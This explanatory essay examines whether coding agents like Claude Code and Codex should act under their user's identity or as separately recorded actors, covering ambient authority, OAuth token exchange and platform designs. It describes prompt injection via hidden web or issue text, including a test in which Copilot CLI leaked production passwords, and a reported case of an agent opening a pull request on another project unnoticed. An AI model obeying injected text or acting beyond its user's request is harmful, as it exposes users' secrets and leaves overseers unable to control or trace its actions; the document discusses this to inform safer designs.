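# Coding agents as extensions of their user: the pair-programmer framing and who answers for what the agent does

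## What it means for a coding agent to act as its user

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out programming tasks. A developer types a request in plain English, and the agent edits files, runs commands and calls online services until the task is finished. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Such agents often run on the developer's computer under the developer's account. The agent can then access the developer's files, keys and saved logins, and other computers record its actions as the developer's.

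Programmers and security engineers disagree about how to treat an agent that acts as its user. Some regard it as a tool, no more a separate party than a compiler is. Others think it needs its own identity and record, even if a person answers for it. Marketing has added to the confusion. When GitHub launched Copilot in 2021, it called the product an "AI pair programmer", after the practice of two people programming together.

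### Pair programming

In pair programming, two programmers write the same code together at one computer. The practice is decades old and became widely known in the late 1990s through Extreme Programming, a way of organising software teams. Williams, in *Pair Programming*, calls the person typing the driver and the other person the navigator, whose jobs include watching the driver's work for small and large mistakes. The Agile Alliance, an association that promotes such methods, expects the two to swap roles every few minutes.

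Real pairs divide the work less neatly than the driver and navigator roles suggest. In *The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming*, Chong and Hurlbutt describe observing professional pairs at two startups near San Francisco over four months. Apart from the typing, they found no consistent division of labour. Bryant, Romero and du Boulay got a similar result in *Pair Programming and the Mysterious Role of the Navigator*. They transcribed 24 one-hour sessions at four companies and sorted 14,886 sentences by level of detail. Remarks about spelling and syntax, which the navigator is supposed to make, came to about 2% of the total, and the driver made nearly half of them. They prefer to call the pair a "tag team". Ververs, Lam and Prechelt (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of the Teacher and Student Roles in Pair Programming*, point out that later research has found many more than two roles.

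Pair programmers do see what each other is doing and can object before it happens, and they take joint responsibility for the code. But the partner with the keyboard has more say. In one session that Chong and Hurlbutt recorded, a programmer told his partner to skip ahead in the debugger, and the partner, who had the keyboard, mildly refused and carried on. Small disagreements often ended that way, because undoing a finished action took more effort than accepting it. When one of the teams tried a single keyboard per pair instead of two, the partner without it seemed more likely to lose focus, and one developer recalled drinking coffee while the other did the work.

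### How a coding agent works

A developer who uses a coding agent hands over the keyboard for much of the session. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model combined with a harness. The model by itself only produces text. The harness is an ordinary program, often running on the developer's machine, that turns some of that text into actions.

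*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the developer's request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools, such as one that runs shell commands. The model returns either a message for the developer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message instead. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls.

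The standard example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* is the request "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. The developer can press Escape to stop the agent at any point, just as a pair programmer can stop their partner, but may not see each step in time to do so. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. Recent versions start in an automatic mode, where a classifier checks most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking anyone.

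### Accounts, credentials and ambient authority

Operating systems such as Windows, macOS and Linux decide what a program may do mainly based on who started it. Each running program carries the identity of a user account, and when it tries to open a file, the system checks that account's permissions, regardless of the program's purpose. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window and perhaps save a game, but runs with all of its user's authority and could read that person's email without breaking any of the system's rules. Phones now restrict what apps can access, but programs that a developer starts from the command line still largely work this way.

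Besides the project's files, a developer's account usually holds SSH keys, small files that prove the developer's identity to servers and code-hosting sites; saved logins for cloud providers such as Amazon; and GitHub tokens, strings of characters that let a program act on GitHub as the account's owner. Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, adds deployment keys and production passwords, which often sit in the folders the agent is reading. The agents' makers acknowledge this access. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too", and Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, writes that Codex has a real user's permissions by default.

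Security researchers use the term ambient authority for permission that a program has because of the account it runs under, without anyone granting it for the task. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the right person walks up to it.

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that make the alternative easier to see. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` copies one file to another. It receives only the two names, and since its user might name any file, it needs access to all of them. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same effect, but the shell opens the two files first and passes them to `cat` already open, so `cat` needs no other file access. A coding agent is like `cp`, but a request such as "Fix the failing test" doesn't even name a file. The agent has to find out what it needs as it works,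 which is a fair reason to give it wide access. The doors-without-keys picture also fits keys and tokens. A program must present them, but in practice git and the cloud tools look up the saved credential themselves, so an agent that runs `git push` doesn't have to choose one.

A sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program, can narrow all this. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere but write only in the project folder, and according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it starts with no network access. On Windows, Wiesen and his colleagues could not write a firewall rule that applied only to the agent's commands while those commands ran as the real user. The current version therefore creates two extra local accounts, one of which the firewall cuts off from the network, and runs the commands under those accounts.

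Restricting an agent's direct access doesn't fully limit what it can cause, though. Miller and Shapiro separate permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which includes what it can bring about through others. An agent that can write only in the project folder can still change a build script, and if the developer later runs that script, it will have the developer's full permissions.

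In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard for passing on access rights, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, one party acts with another's rights and the receiving system cannot tell the two apart, as when an assistant signs a letter with the director's name. Under delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity, as when the assistant signs their own name "for the director", and the credential typically names both parties.

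Impersonation in this sense need not be dishonest, and it can be limited. Jones and colleagues allow for an impersonating credential that works only once, or only for a narrow set of actions. The choice of how much an agent can access is therefore separate from the choice of whose name goes into the record. An agent that uses the developer's saved key skips the credential exchange that the standard describes, but the server receives the same information as it would under impersonation.

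### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer, using an ordinary local setup with no sandbox, tells a coding agent to "fix the failing test and open a pull request". A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review and approve before it goes into the main code.

1. The agent edits a source file. What lets it do so is the developer's login session on the computer, because the harness runs under that account. The file system stores the developer as the file's owner, along with the time of the change. It has no field for the program that made the edit.
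2. The agent runs the tests in a shell. The new process inherits the developer's account, and the system lists it under the developer's name. If a test calls a cloud service, it will typically use the developer's saved cloud login, and the provider's log will show that login.
3. The agent commits the change, which means saving it in the project's history with git, the standard version-control program. Git asks for no credential here. It copies a name and an email address from the developer's settings and stores them as the commit's author and committer.
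4. The agent pushes the commit, that is, uploads it to GitHub. Now a remote system wants proof of identity, and git presents the developer's SSH key or a saved token. GitHub records the push under the account that the key or token belongs to.
5. The agent opens the pull request. Git has no such feature, so the agent goes through GitHub's own interface, usually with a command-line tool in which the developer has already logged in. GitHub shows the owner of that login as the person who opened the request.

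The developer's name appears at all five steps. The agent's name can also appear as text. For example, Claude Code adds attribution lines to commits and pull requests, and the user can change or remove those lines.

Work up to and including the commit normally stays on the developer's machine, and Claude Code can undo its file edits from snapshots it takes beforehand. It cannot undo actions on remote systems this way, and a push sends any mistake beyond the developer's machine. Codex's default settings add a check at about this point by turning off network access, so a push fails until the developer approves it. Git still uses the developer's key for an approved push.

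In *The Attribution Problem*, the developer kody-w describes how Claude Code wrote 338 lines of code for somebody else's open-source project, copied the repository, pushed a branch and opened a pull request, all under kody-w's identity. The project merged it on January 25, 2026, and kody-w learned of it weeks later, when someone mentioned it. The pull request's description included the line "Generated with Claude Code", but the project's contributor list credits kody-w, who reports having written none of the code. This is one developer's account, and it leaves unclear what instruction started the agent's work.

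### Who caused it, who answers for it, who pays

When people ask who was responsible for something that went wrong, they can mean several things. They may be asking whose action caused the outcome. They may be asking who is accountable, meaning who must explain what happened and take the consequences at work or in the project. Or they may be asking who pays. That may depend on a contract, an insurance policy or a court, and the payer may well be a company that had no part in the work.

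The party that causes a harm, the party that must answer for it and the party that suffers it can be different. Heaton recounts a test in which the security firm Adversa AI had Copilot CLI read a web page containing hidden instructions, in a mode where the agent does not stop to ask. The contents of a file of the kind that holds production passwords reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later. Miller and colleagues use the term confused deputy for a program that someone has manipulated into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The page's author and the agent together caused the leak, while the developer had only asked the agent to read a page. GitHub declined to treat the result as a vulnerability on the grounds that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content, which implies that the user must answer for the leak. In a real attack, the harm would probably have fallen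 first on the business whose passwords were leaked.

Developers seem fairly settled that people remain accountable for what coding agents do. Ververs and colleagues found this view in the writings of four early adopters from 2025 and in a 2026 survey of practitioners, even as agents took on more of the work. The study is exploratory and isn't meant to represent all developers. It also records how developers see their own role, which an employer or a court may see differently.

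On the tool view, a coding agent is an instrument of its user, and anything it does with the user's account counts as the user's own action. The user chose the tool and set it to work, so a record that shows only the user's name is correct.

On the separate-actor view, an agent takes steps that its user neither specified nor saw, so it should have its own identity, permissions and record. A person may still have to answer for the outcome, but the log should show whether the user or the agent acted.

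## The case for treating the agent as the developer's tool

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still has the final say over its kernel, the core of the operating system, is probably the best-known programmer to describe AI as a tool. In January 2026 the kernel's developers were drafting guidelines on machine-generated code. One of them, Lorenzo Stoakes, thought it silly to call language models "just another tool" when they could flood the project with low-quality patches. Torvalds (2026) replied that people who send such patches would never label them, so guidelines could only help contributors who act in good faith. He also wanted to keep the kernel's documentation out of the wider argument about AI, and he did so by calling AI "just a tool". By July he was stating as plain fact that "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

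In October another developer asked for clear expectations about AI use. Torvalds suggested sarcastically that the project should ban compilers too and make everyone write assembly code, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The comparison suits the tool view because compilers produce huge amounts of machine code that hardly anyone reads, yet nobody lists a compiler as a contributor. But Torvalds was talking about how people write patches they then submit themselves. The tool view needs more than this comparison to cover the harder case of an agent that pushes code and calls cloud services under its user's account.

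### Four arguments for the tool view

An employer can dismiss a developer and a court can make them pay damages, but a language model has no job or money to lose, so somebody else has to answer for what it does. Ververs and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a RACI matrix, a project-management chart showing who does each task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. In their reading of early adopters' writings, a coding agent can do some of the work, and a developer can consult it, but it "can never be accountable for any task".

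This doesn't yet single out the user, since a court can also make the agent's manufacturer pay. The argument for holding the user responsible is that they chose the tool, gave it the task and accepted the result. Armin Ronacher, an early adopter, writes of AI tools that "they don't absolve you of responsibility". GitHub similarly attributed the leak in Adversa AI's test to the user's choice to point the agent at untrusted content. Much of the argument depends on acceptance. A developer who reads a change and then submits it has plainly adopted it. If the agent deletes something before the developer looks, the developer chose the tool and set the task but never accepted the result.

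An agent also needs the developer's files and programs to be of much use. With Claude's help, Ronacher set up his Amazon cloud infrastructure in a few days instead of weeks. Peter Steinberger, another early adopter, advises picking online services that come with command-line programs, because agents can use them with one line of instruction. The developer is often already logged in to these programs. If the agent had its own account, the developer would have to grant it access service by service. If they ended up copying all of their own permissions, the only gain would be that the log recorded the agent's actions under a different name.

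Finally, naming the agent alongside the developer gives people someone else to blame. Well before coding agents existed, lawyers worried that if contract law treated a machine as a person, the human who set it up could claim that somebody else had made the offer. Kernel developers have been careful about wording, perhaps for similar reasons. When Sasha Levin first disclosed that a language model had helped with a patch, he used the tag "Co-developed-by", which normally credits a human co-author. LWN, a news site that covers the kernel, reported that David Hildenbrand suggested "Assisted-by" instead.

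### How developers divide the work

Ververs and colleagues studied the writings of four early adopters: Ronacher, Steinberger, Mitchell Hashimoto and Simon Willison. They used open coding, which means labelling each passage by topic and then grouping the labels into categories. All four accepted full accountability, but in different ways. Hashimoto won't ship code he doesn't understand. Steinberger no longer reads most of the code and relies on knowing how the system fits together. Willison thinks his job is to deliver code he has proved to work.

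The researchers then ran a survey from August 4 to September 15, 2026. They kept 242 of the 413 people who answered at least one question, dropping those who skipped too many of the central questions, gave the same answer to all of them or failed an attention check. Of these, 171 used coding agents at least monthly and 69 counted as non-users. In the main questions, respondents rated who should do each of 19 tasks, on a five-point scale from the human alone to the agent alone. The table gives some of the users' answers.

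| Task | Human alone or mainly | About equally | Agent alone or mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgment that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Writing code and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Mechanical clean-up and fixes | 8% | 14% | 78% |

Users now shared with the agent two tasks that the early adopters had kept for themselves in 2025: judging which information the agent needs and splitting work into pieces that a person can review. Humans still decided whether to ship, and 96% of non-users also wanted humans to make that decision. Ververs and colleagues asked about accountability only after asking about tasks, so that the question wouldn't nudge people toward assigning tasks to humans. Nearly all users and non-users agreed that developers must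 answer for their agents' mistakes.

The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany, although Germans and non-Germans gave similar answers. The researchers asked only who *should* do each task, and a developer who believes that humans should make the final judgment may still approve a change without careful review when busy.

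### The Linux kernel's rule on sign-offs

Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each patch. By doing so, they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short declaration that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), senior kernel developers agreed at a summit in late 2025 that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable. The policy that followed came out with Linux 7.0.

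The current version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can "legally certify" the certificate of origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". A later passage on finding bugs lets the agent write, test and commit a fix, but it "must never send anything itself".

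That settles who answers for a patch, but it offers only limited support for agents acting as their users. The Linux kernel's leader calls AI just another tool, yet the project forbids it to sign in the developer's name. The kernel's bug-fixing procedure also rules out what kody-w's agent did when it opened a pull request on somebody else's project without kody-w noticing.

The policy barely covers what happens on the developer's machine before that, including what the agent may access and whose name git puts on its commits. No technical check enforces the ban on signing, since a sign-off is a line of text that an agent could type as easily as a person. The policy applies only to kernel contributions, so it doesn't help a company whose agent has wrecked its servers.

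### Electronic agents in US contract law

American contract law has had a version of the tool view since 1999, when the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts laws for states to adopt, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the act, an "electronic agent" is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". In their official comment, the drafters call such a program "a tool" of the person using it, and reason that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results because "the tool has no independent volition of its own".

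Section 9 of the act attributes an electronic record to a person if it "was the act of the person", and the comment extends this to acts of the person's electronic agent. The drafters wanted to keep people from attributing the record to the machine instead. One of their examples is a computer that issues a purchase order in its owner's name when stock reaches a set level. A coding agent can do much the same, and Steinberger's has instructions for registering internet domains. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably make binding purchases for their users under the act, even without human review. So an American developer whose agent bought a domain would very likely owe the fee.

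But the act covers only transactions between two or more persons. Deleting a database or merging a faulty change is not a transaction, so other law decides who is liable for the damage. Even within a transaction, the act usually leaves the agent's own errors to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. The drafters also assumed a program that could act only within its preset programming. They thought that AI might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts might then read the definition differently. A coding agent that chooses each command based on the result of the last one arguably acts autonomously in this sense.

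### Answering for an act and being recorded as doing it

If all four arguments succeed, a person must answer for what the agent does, and that person is usually its user. But a person can answer for an act without being recorded as the one who did it. The examples written for the transactions act include an employee alongside the computer. If an authorized employee types the employer's name on an order, the order is also the employer's. The employee is still a separate actor, and the company must pay for the order even if it records which employee placed it. The user's accountability therefore doesn't by itself justify having the agent impersonate them.

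Developers who accept full accountability still seem to distinguish their own work from the agent's. Users surveyed by Ververs and colleagues overwhelmingly agreed that a mistake in agent-generated code can be the agent's error, the human's or both, yet they still held the developer accountable. Ronacher thinks nobody can transfer ownership to an AI, but he also wants to "better understand genuine human input and tell it apart from machine output", and would like to see the prompts and failed attempts.

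An agent also doesn't need to act under the developer's name to get access. On Windows, Codex runs its commands under separate local accounts and can still work on the developer's project. Willison recommends giving agents credentials for test systems where possible, and setting a tight budget limit on any credential that allows spending.

The compiler comparison also has a weakness, because source code determines a compiler's output, while a developer's request to an agent leaves open which files will change and which commands will run. Ververs and colleagues write that "Agents are tools", but they add that agents are complex adaptive systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. Compilers also aren't anonymous. The common ones write their name and version into the programs they build, and nobody takes that as shifting the blame to the compiler. Whether people would shift blame to a named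 agent is a question about human behaviour, so an experiment on "AI employees" is better evidence than an analogy.

### What a second name costs

Defenders of the tool view can best reply that giving the agent its own account adds work. Somebody has to create the account, decide what the agent may access and manage another set of keys, but the same developer still has to judge the agent's change on the same grounds as before and decide whether to accept it.

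The kernel project has tried a simple way of adding a second name. Its policy originally required an "Assisted-by" tag that named the agent and the model version. In July 2026 Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, wrote a patch to shorten this to "Assisted-by: LLM", because he thought model names gave companies free advertising and added "little or no useful information". Corbet (2026), who posted the patch for discussion, said at least one maintainer was already removing the tags. Another developer thought it would be more useful to know how much the model had done, and offered sample tags ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner (2026) replied that he would rather drop the kernel-wide rule and let individual parts of the project set their own.

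Jeff Layton (2026) proposed removing the requirement, and wrote, "It's not clear why we want to collect this info in the first place." Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another senior maintainer, objected that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas, but he had changed his mind by October. By then, Levin had himself proposed removing the requirement. Linuxiac reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed AI use to be much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others left the tag out on purpose. The Linux kernel documentation still required the tag in September, but the current version doesn't.

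This is good evidence that a label people have to add by hand won't be reliable. It is weaker evidence against giving an agent its own account, because a server can log which account made a request even if nobody mentions it. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes LWN's report that the maintainers still want to know how a patch was created, but want that information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, and no longer in the permanent changelog. The blogger objects that if terrible defects turn up later, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them.

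The kernel also has safeguards that many users of coding agents lack. A person is supposed to send each patch, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it, even if a tag is missing. An agent that changes a live cloud service under its user's login may face neither check, and anyone investigating afterwards may have only the log to rely on.

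## The case for treating the agent as a separate actor

Suppose a company's database is deleted, and the log shows that the command came from the account of a developer named Dana. If only Dana uses that account, an investigator can ask Dana why. If a coding agent uses it too, the same log entry could mean that Dana typed the command, that Dana asked the agent to run it, that the agent picked the wrong database while doing something else, or that the agent followed an instruction on a web page Dana never saw.

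People who want agents to have their own identity mostly agree that Dana has to answer for the deletion. They object to a record that leaves the investigator unable to tell these cases apart.

### Weak evidence of what the user wanted

People who run an ordinary program usually know roughly what it will do. An agent's behaviour is often "generated at runtime", in the words of Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), because the model may write new code for each request. A developer who asked the agent only to make a failing test pass might have refused one of its steps if consulted.

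The agent also reads text that strangers wrote. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns of "cross-prompt injection", in which malicious text in a document or on the screen overrides the agent's instructions. On GitHub, someone can hide such text in an issue (a bug report or request filed with a project) by writing it as an HTML comment, which browsers don't display. According to *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot coding agent*, GitHub removes these comments before its own agent reads the issue. This doesn't remove visible instructions or protect a local agent that reads the web.

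The more often a log entry would appear when the account's owner hadn't wanted the action, the less an investigator can infer from it about the owner's intent. When only a person uses the account, an unwanted action requires a mistake or a stolen password. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one turn has many more chances to do something the owner didn't want, so each entry is weaker evidence of intent. Even if the owner is responsible either way, the company still has to decide whether to talk to the owner or look for an attacker.

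A separate identity solves only part of this problem. If the log shows that Dana's agent deleted the database, the investigator knows that Dana didn't type the command. The investigator still needs the prompts and whatever the agent had been reading to find out why it ran the command.

### One account, one person

Security controls often assume that an account stands for one person. GitHub's *Terms of Service* allow only one person to use a login. They also allow "machine accounts" for automated tasks, provided that a human sets up the account and takes responsibility for its actions. An agent working under a developer's login might not technically break the one-person rule, since it isn't a second person, but it causes much the same confusion about who did what as a shared password does.

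Microsoft's first security goal for agents on Windows is non-repudiation, which it defines as making an agent's actions observable and distinguishable from the user's. In computer security, the word usually means that nobody can credibly deny what they did. If a developer who shares an account with an agent deletes a database by hand and blames the agent, the account log won't show which of them did it. Naming the agent as a separate actor makes such a claim easier to check. Supporters of the tool view worry that it also gives people someone to blame, but people can blame an unnamed agent too.

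An agent with its own account can also have fewer permissions than its user. In *Agent Identity for Git Commits*, Poehnelt suggests giving the agent's account write access only to specific repositories (each holds a project's code and history), so that a mistake does less damage. The developer can also shut off that account and keep working. A sandbox or a limited token can do much the same under the developer's name, but most systems attach permissions to accounts, so a second account is often the easiest way to limit an agent, as it was for Codex on Windows.

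### A recorded delegate or a colleague

One version of the separate-actor view treats the agent as a delegate. The agent has its own name but acts only for a particular person, and the record shows both. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) takes this position. It observes that agents often impersonate users in ways outside services can't see, for instance by operating a browser, and recommends tokens that contain both identities. Similarly, the first requirement in *Overlaying Governance* (2026) is that agents "should not impersonate users" and must work only under a user's delegation.

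*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates two relations between a person and an agent. Ownership ties the agent to the human who is responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a right for a limited time. In the paper's example, Alice lets an agent she owns trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Afterwards, the agent can no longer trade, but Alice still owns it. A developer could likewise own a coding agent for a year and give it access to one repository for an afternoon.

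The other version treats the agent as a colleague with its own role. Microsoft comes closest to this position with Entra, the directory service companies use to manage staff accounts. An agent in Entra can have a user account, which Microsoft suggests for "long-term digital employees" that need mailboxes, chat access and a place in HR systems. A company can also assign the agent a human manager, who then sees it listed as reporting to them.

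Microsoft still doesn't expect the agent to answer for anything. An agent identity can have a sponsor, which Microsoft describes as the human user or group accountable for the agent. The agent's user account can't have a password or hold privileged administrator roles. The main practical difference between a delegate and a colleague is that a delegate borrows a user's permissions for a task, while a colleague has its own and can work without being asked.

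The delegate version fits a coding agent that fixes a test at a developer's request, because someone asked for the work. When an agent updates a project's libraries every night, nobody requests each run, and the company has to give the agent some permissions of its own. The company can do that without calling the agent an employee, a label that may affect how carefully people check its work.

### A token that names both parties

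OAuth is a family of standards for letting a program use an online service on someone's behalf. The program presents a token, usually a signed piece of data, with each request. The token-exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, also known as RFC 8693, describes how a program can trade one token for another:

1. The program sends a "subject token", which represents the user, to a server that issues tokens.
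2. If it wants to act as a delegate, it also sends an "actor token", which represents the program itself. The user's token can include a field listing who may act for them.
3. The server checks what it has received and issues a new token for a particular service.

Adapted to a coding agent, their sample of a delegation token looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
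  "exp": 1796432400,
  "scope": "open-pull-request",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent@example.com" }
}
```

The first two fields identify the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. The next two give the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970, and what the holder may do. The `sub` (subject) field names Dana, and `act` names the agent as the party acting for Dana. Without `act`, this would be an impersonation token, which would identify only Dana to the service. A program that sends no actor token can get only an impersonation token.

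If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the new token can name the second agent in `act` and put the first one inside it. The service must then base its decision on Dana and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as history. Under the standard, whether to issue tokens with two names is up to the server's policy. A second name doesn't narrow what the token permits. To do that, Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the scope and lifetime of delegated rights.

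The standard dates from January 2020, before coding agents, and only the actor's address in the sample marks it as an AI system. A service couldn't rely on an address like that to tell a program from a person. Existing standards don't define a common format that includes the type of actor, so companies use their own conventions. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one.

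### How GitLab combines two identities

GitLab, a code-hosting service, has such a convention. GitLab's *Composite identity* describes a single token that combines the user who started the work with a service account (an account for a program). When a company turns on an agent for a project, GitLab creates the service account and gives it the Developer role there. The service account then makes the commits and opens the merge request, which is GitLab's name for a pull request.

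The agent can do only what both the user and its service account are allowed to do. It gets the Developer role even if the user has the more powerful Maintainer role. The same goes for projects. If Dana has access to projects A, B and C, and the service account belongs to B, C and D, the agent can work only in B and C. It can't use Dana's access to A, and Dana can't use it to get into D. But the rule doesn't limit the agent to what the task needs. If Dana's request concerns only B, the agent can still access C, even if Dana has never used it there.

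Although the service account does the work, GitLab counts Dana as the author of the merge request. It does so because compliance frameworks such as SOC 2 (which auditors use to assess service companies) and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (an American law on financial reporting) typically require separation of duties, meaning that the person who writes a change can't also approve it for release. If the service account counted as the author, Dana could ask for a change and then approve it, with no second person involved. GitLab holds that, for compliance, "prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing the code yourself".

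A supporter of the tool view could have written that sentence. GitLab can accept it and still give the agent an identity, because it records who made the commits separately from who counts as the author of the request. But this arrangement doesn't apply to GitLab's agentic chat in the editor, which is the closest thing GitLab has to a pair programmer. Scheduled jobs also have no human user whose permissions could limit them, so only the service account's role does.

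### GitHub's cloud agent and the requester's approval

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on a temporary machine away from the developer's computer. When a developer assigns it an issue, it writes the code and opens a pull request. According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot is the author of the commits and the person who started the task is the co-author. Each commit message links to a log of the session, so reviewers can see why the agent made a change.

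Anyone can type any name into a commit, so GitHub's Copilot cloud agent also signs its commits cryptographically. GitHub announced this in April (*Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). Before then, the agent couldn't work in repositories that required signatures.

The cloud agent has access only to the repository it is working on and can push to only one branch, which is kept separate from the main code. GitHub treats it "like an outside contributor", according to its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). A person must therefore approve automated jobs, which may have access to passwords and keys, before they run on the agent's changes. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to waive this approval, because waiting for it slows down the agent's testing.

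GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. Since Copilot is the author of the pull requests it creates, that rule wouldn't stop the developer who requested the work from approving them. GitHub therefore has an extra rule, described in *Review output from Copilot*. If a repository requires approvals, the requester's approval doesn't count, and another reviewer has to approve. According to GitHub, an earlier version of the rule prevented a person who had assigned Copilot to an issue from approving the resulting pull request. GitLab and GitHub disagree about who the author is, but both require a second person.

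GitHub doesn't treat all its agents as separate actors. Copilot CLI runs on the developer's machine, and GitHub tells users that they are "ultimately responsible" for the commands it executes. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes an audit log that marks an action as an agent's and names the user it acted for. In February 2026, fuller coverage of sessions in VS Code and Copilot CLI was still to come.

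### Agent accounts on Windows

An operating system can also separate an agent from its user. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) lists "distinct agent accounts" as the first of its principles for agents. Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks and types in Windows programs, runs under its own standard account. The user can share files with it as they would with family members or coworkers who use the same computer.

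The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. The agent can then ask for access to six common folders, including Documents and Downloads, and newer test versions let the user decide separately for each agent. Microsoft says that an agent must never have more rights than the user who started it. One known problem is that a user who tries to shut down the computer while the agent is active may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC", because Windows treats the agent as a separate user.

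Microsoft has since chosen a different arrangement for coding agents. In June 2026 it described two kinds of isolation. Session isolation runs the agent in a Windows session under a separate account, and Windows attributes all the agent's activity to that account. Process isolation runs the agent's code inside the user's own environment and limits the files and websites it can access. Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because developers need quick responses, and Copilot CLI has adopted it.

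In Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the coding agent runs "in the user's session", although Windows can tag its processes and tokens as the agent's. Such a tag would help an investigator without requiring a second account. This design also suggests that even a company committed to separate agent accounts finds them inconvenient for the agents developers use most closely.

### Bot accounts for agents on a developer's machine

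Developers don't have to wait for Microsoft or GitHub. They can create a second GitHub account for a local agent, which GitHub's terms allow, with one free machine account per person. Poehnelt's method is to give that account its own SSH key and have the agent set a few variables each time it runs git. The variables affect only that command, so the developer's own settings stay as they were. This changes some of the steps between a request and a pull request:

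| Step | Identity with Poehnelt's method |
|---|---|
| Editing a file | Developer |
| Running tests, including any cloud login | Developer |
| Committing | Bot |
| Pushing | Bot |
| Opening a pull request | Developer, unless the agent logs in to GitHub's command-line tool as the bot |

For the last step, Coder, which makes an application called Mux for running coding agents, has the agent use the bot's GitHub token. Coder recommends a "classic" token because these are easier to set up, but the permission it selects gives full control of every private repository the bot can access. The bot's limits therefore depend on which repositories the developer adds it to.

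Neither method stops the agent from using the developer's own keys. Poehnelt puts the instructions for using the bot's identity in a file that the agent reads at startup, and an agent that ignores them may well push under the developer's name. A bot account makes the record clearer when the agent follows the instructions, but it won't contain an agent misled by a stranger's text. Poehnelt calls a sandbox without any of the developer's real credentials the "proper" approach, but suggests that it takes too much time.

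### Setup costs

The main objection, as in Poehnelt's joke, is that every extra account means extra work. A new identity may also not work with systems that expect a person. Until August 2026, Copilot couldn't automatically review pull requests written by bots because there was no licensed account to attribute the review to (GitHub, 2026).

More identities can also create new targets for attackers. In Entra, agents don't hold their own credentials but rely on those of a shared template called a blueprint. Compass Security (2026) points out that someone who compromises a blueprint's credentials may affect every agent identity created from it. But the shared blueprint also lets an administrator disable all agents of one kind at once.

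Much of the setup can be automated. GitLab creates its service accounts automatically, and *Overlaying Governance* proposes that an employee's assistant inherit the employee's existing access to documents, so that nobody has to write the rules again. At least within one organisation, this answers the complaint that a developer would have to grant access service by service. Setting up access across several companies' services is harder. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, found no technical standard that covers delegation from beginning to end. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

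Treating the agent as a separate actor is easiest when it runs on a platform such as GitLab or GitHub, where one company controls both the agent and the accounts. It is hardest when the agent runs on a developer's laptop and uses a dozen unrelated services.

### Two accounts, one person

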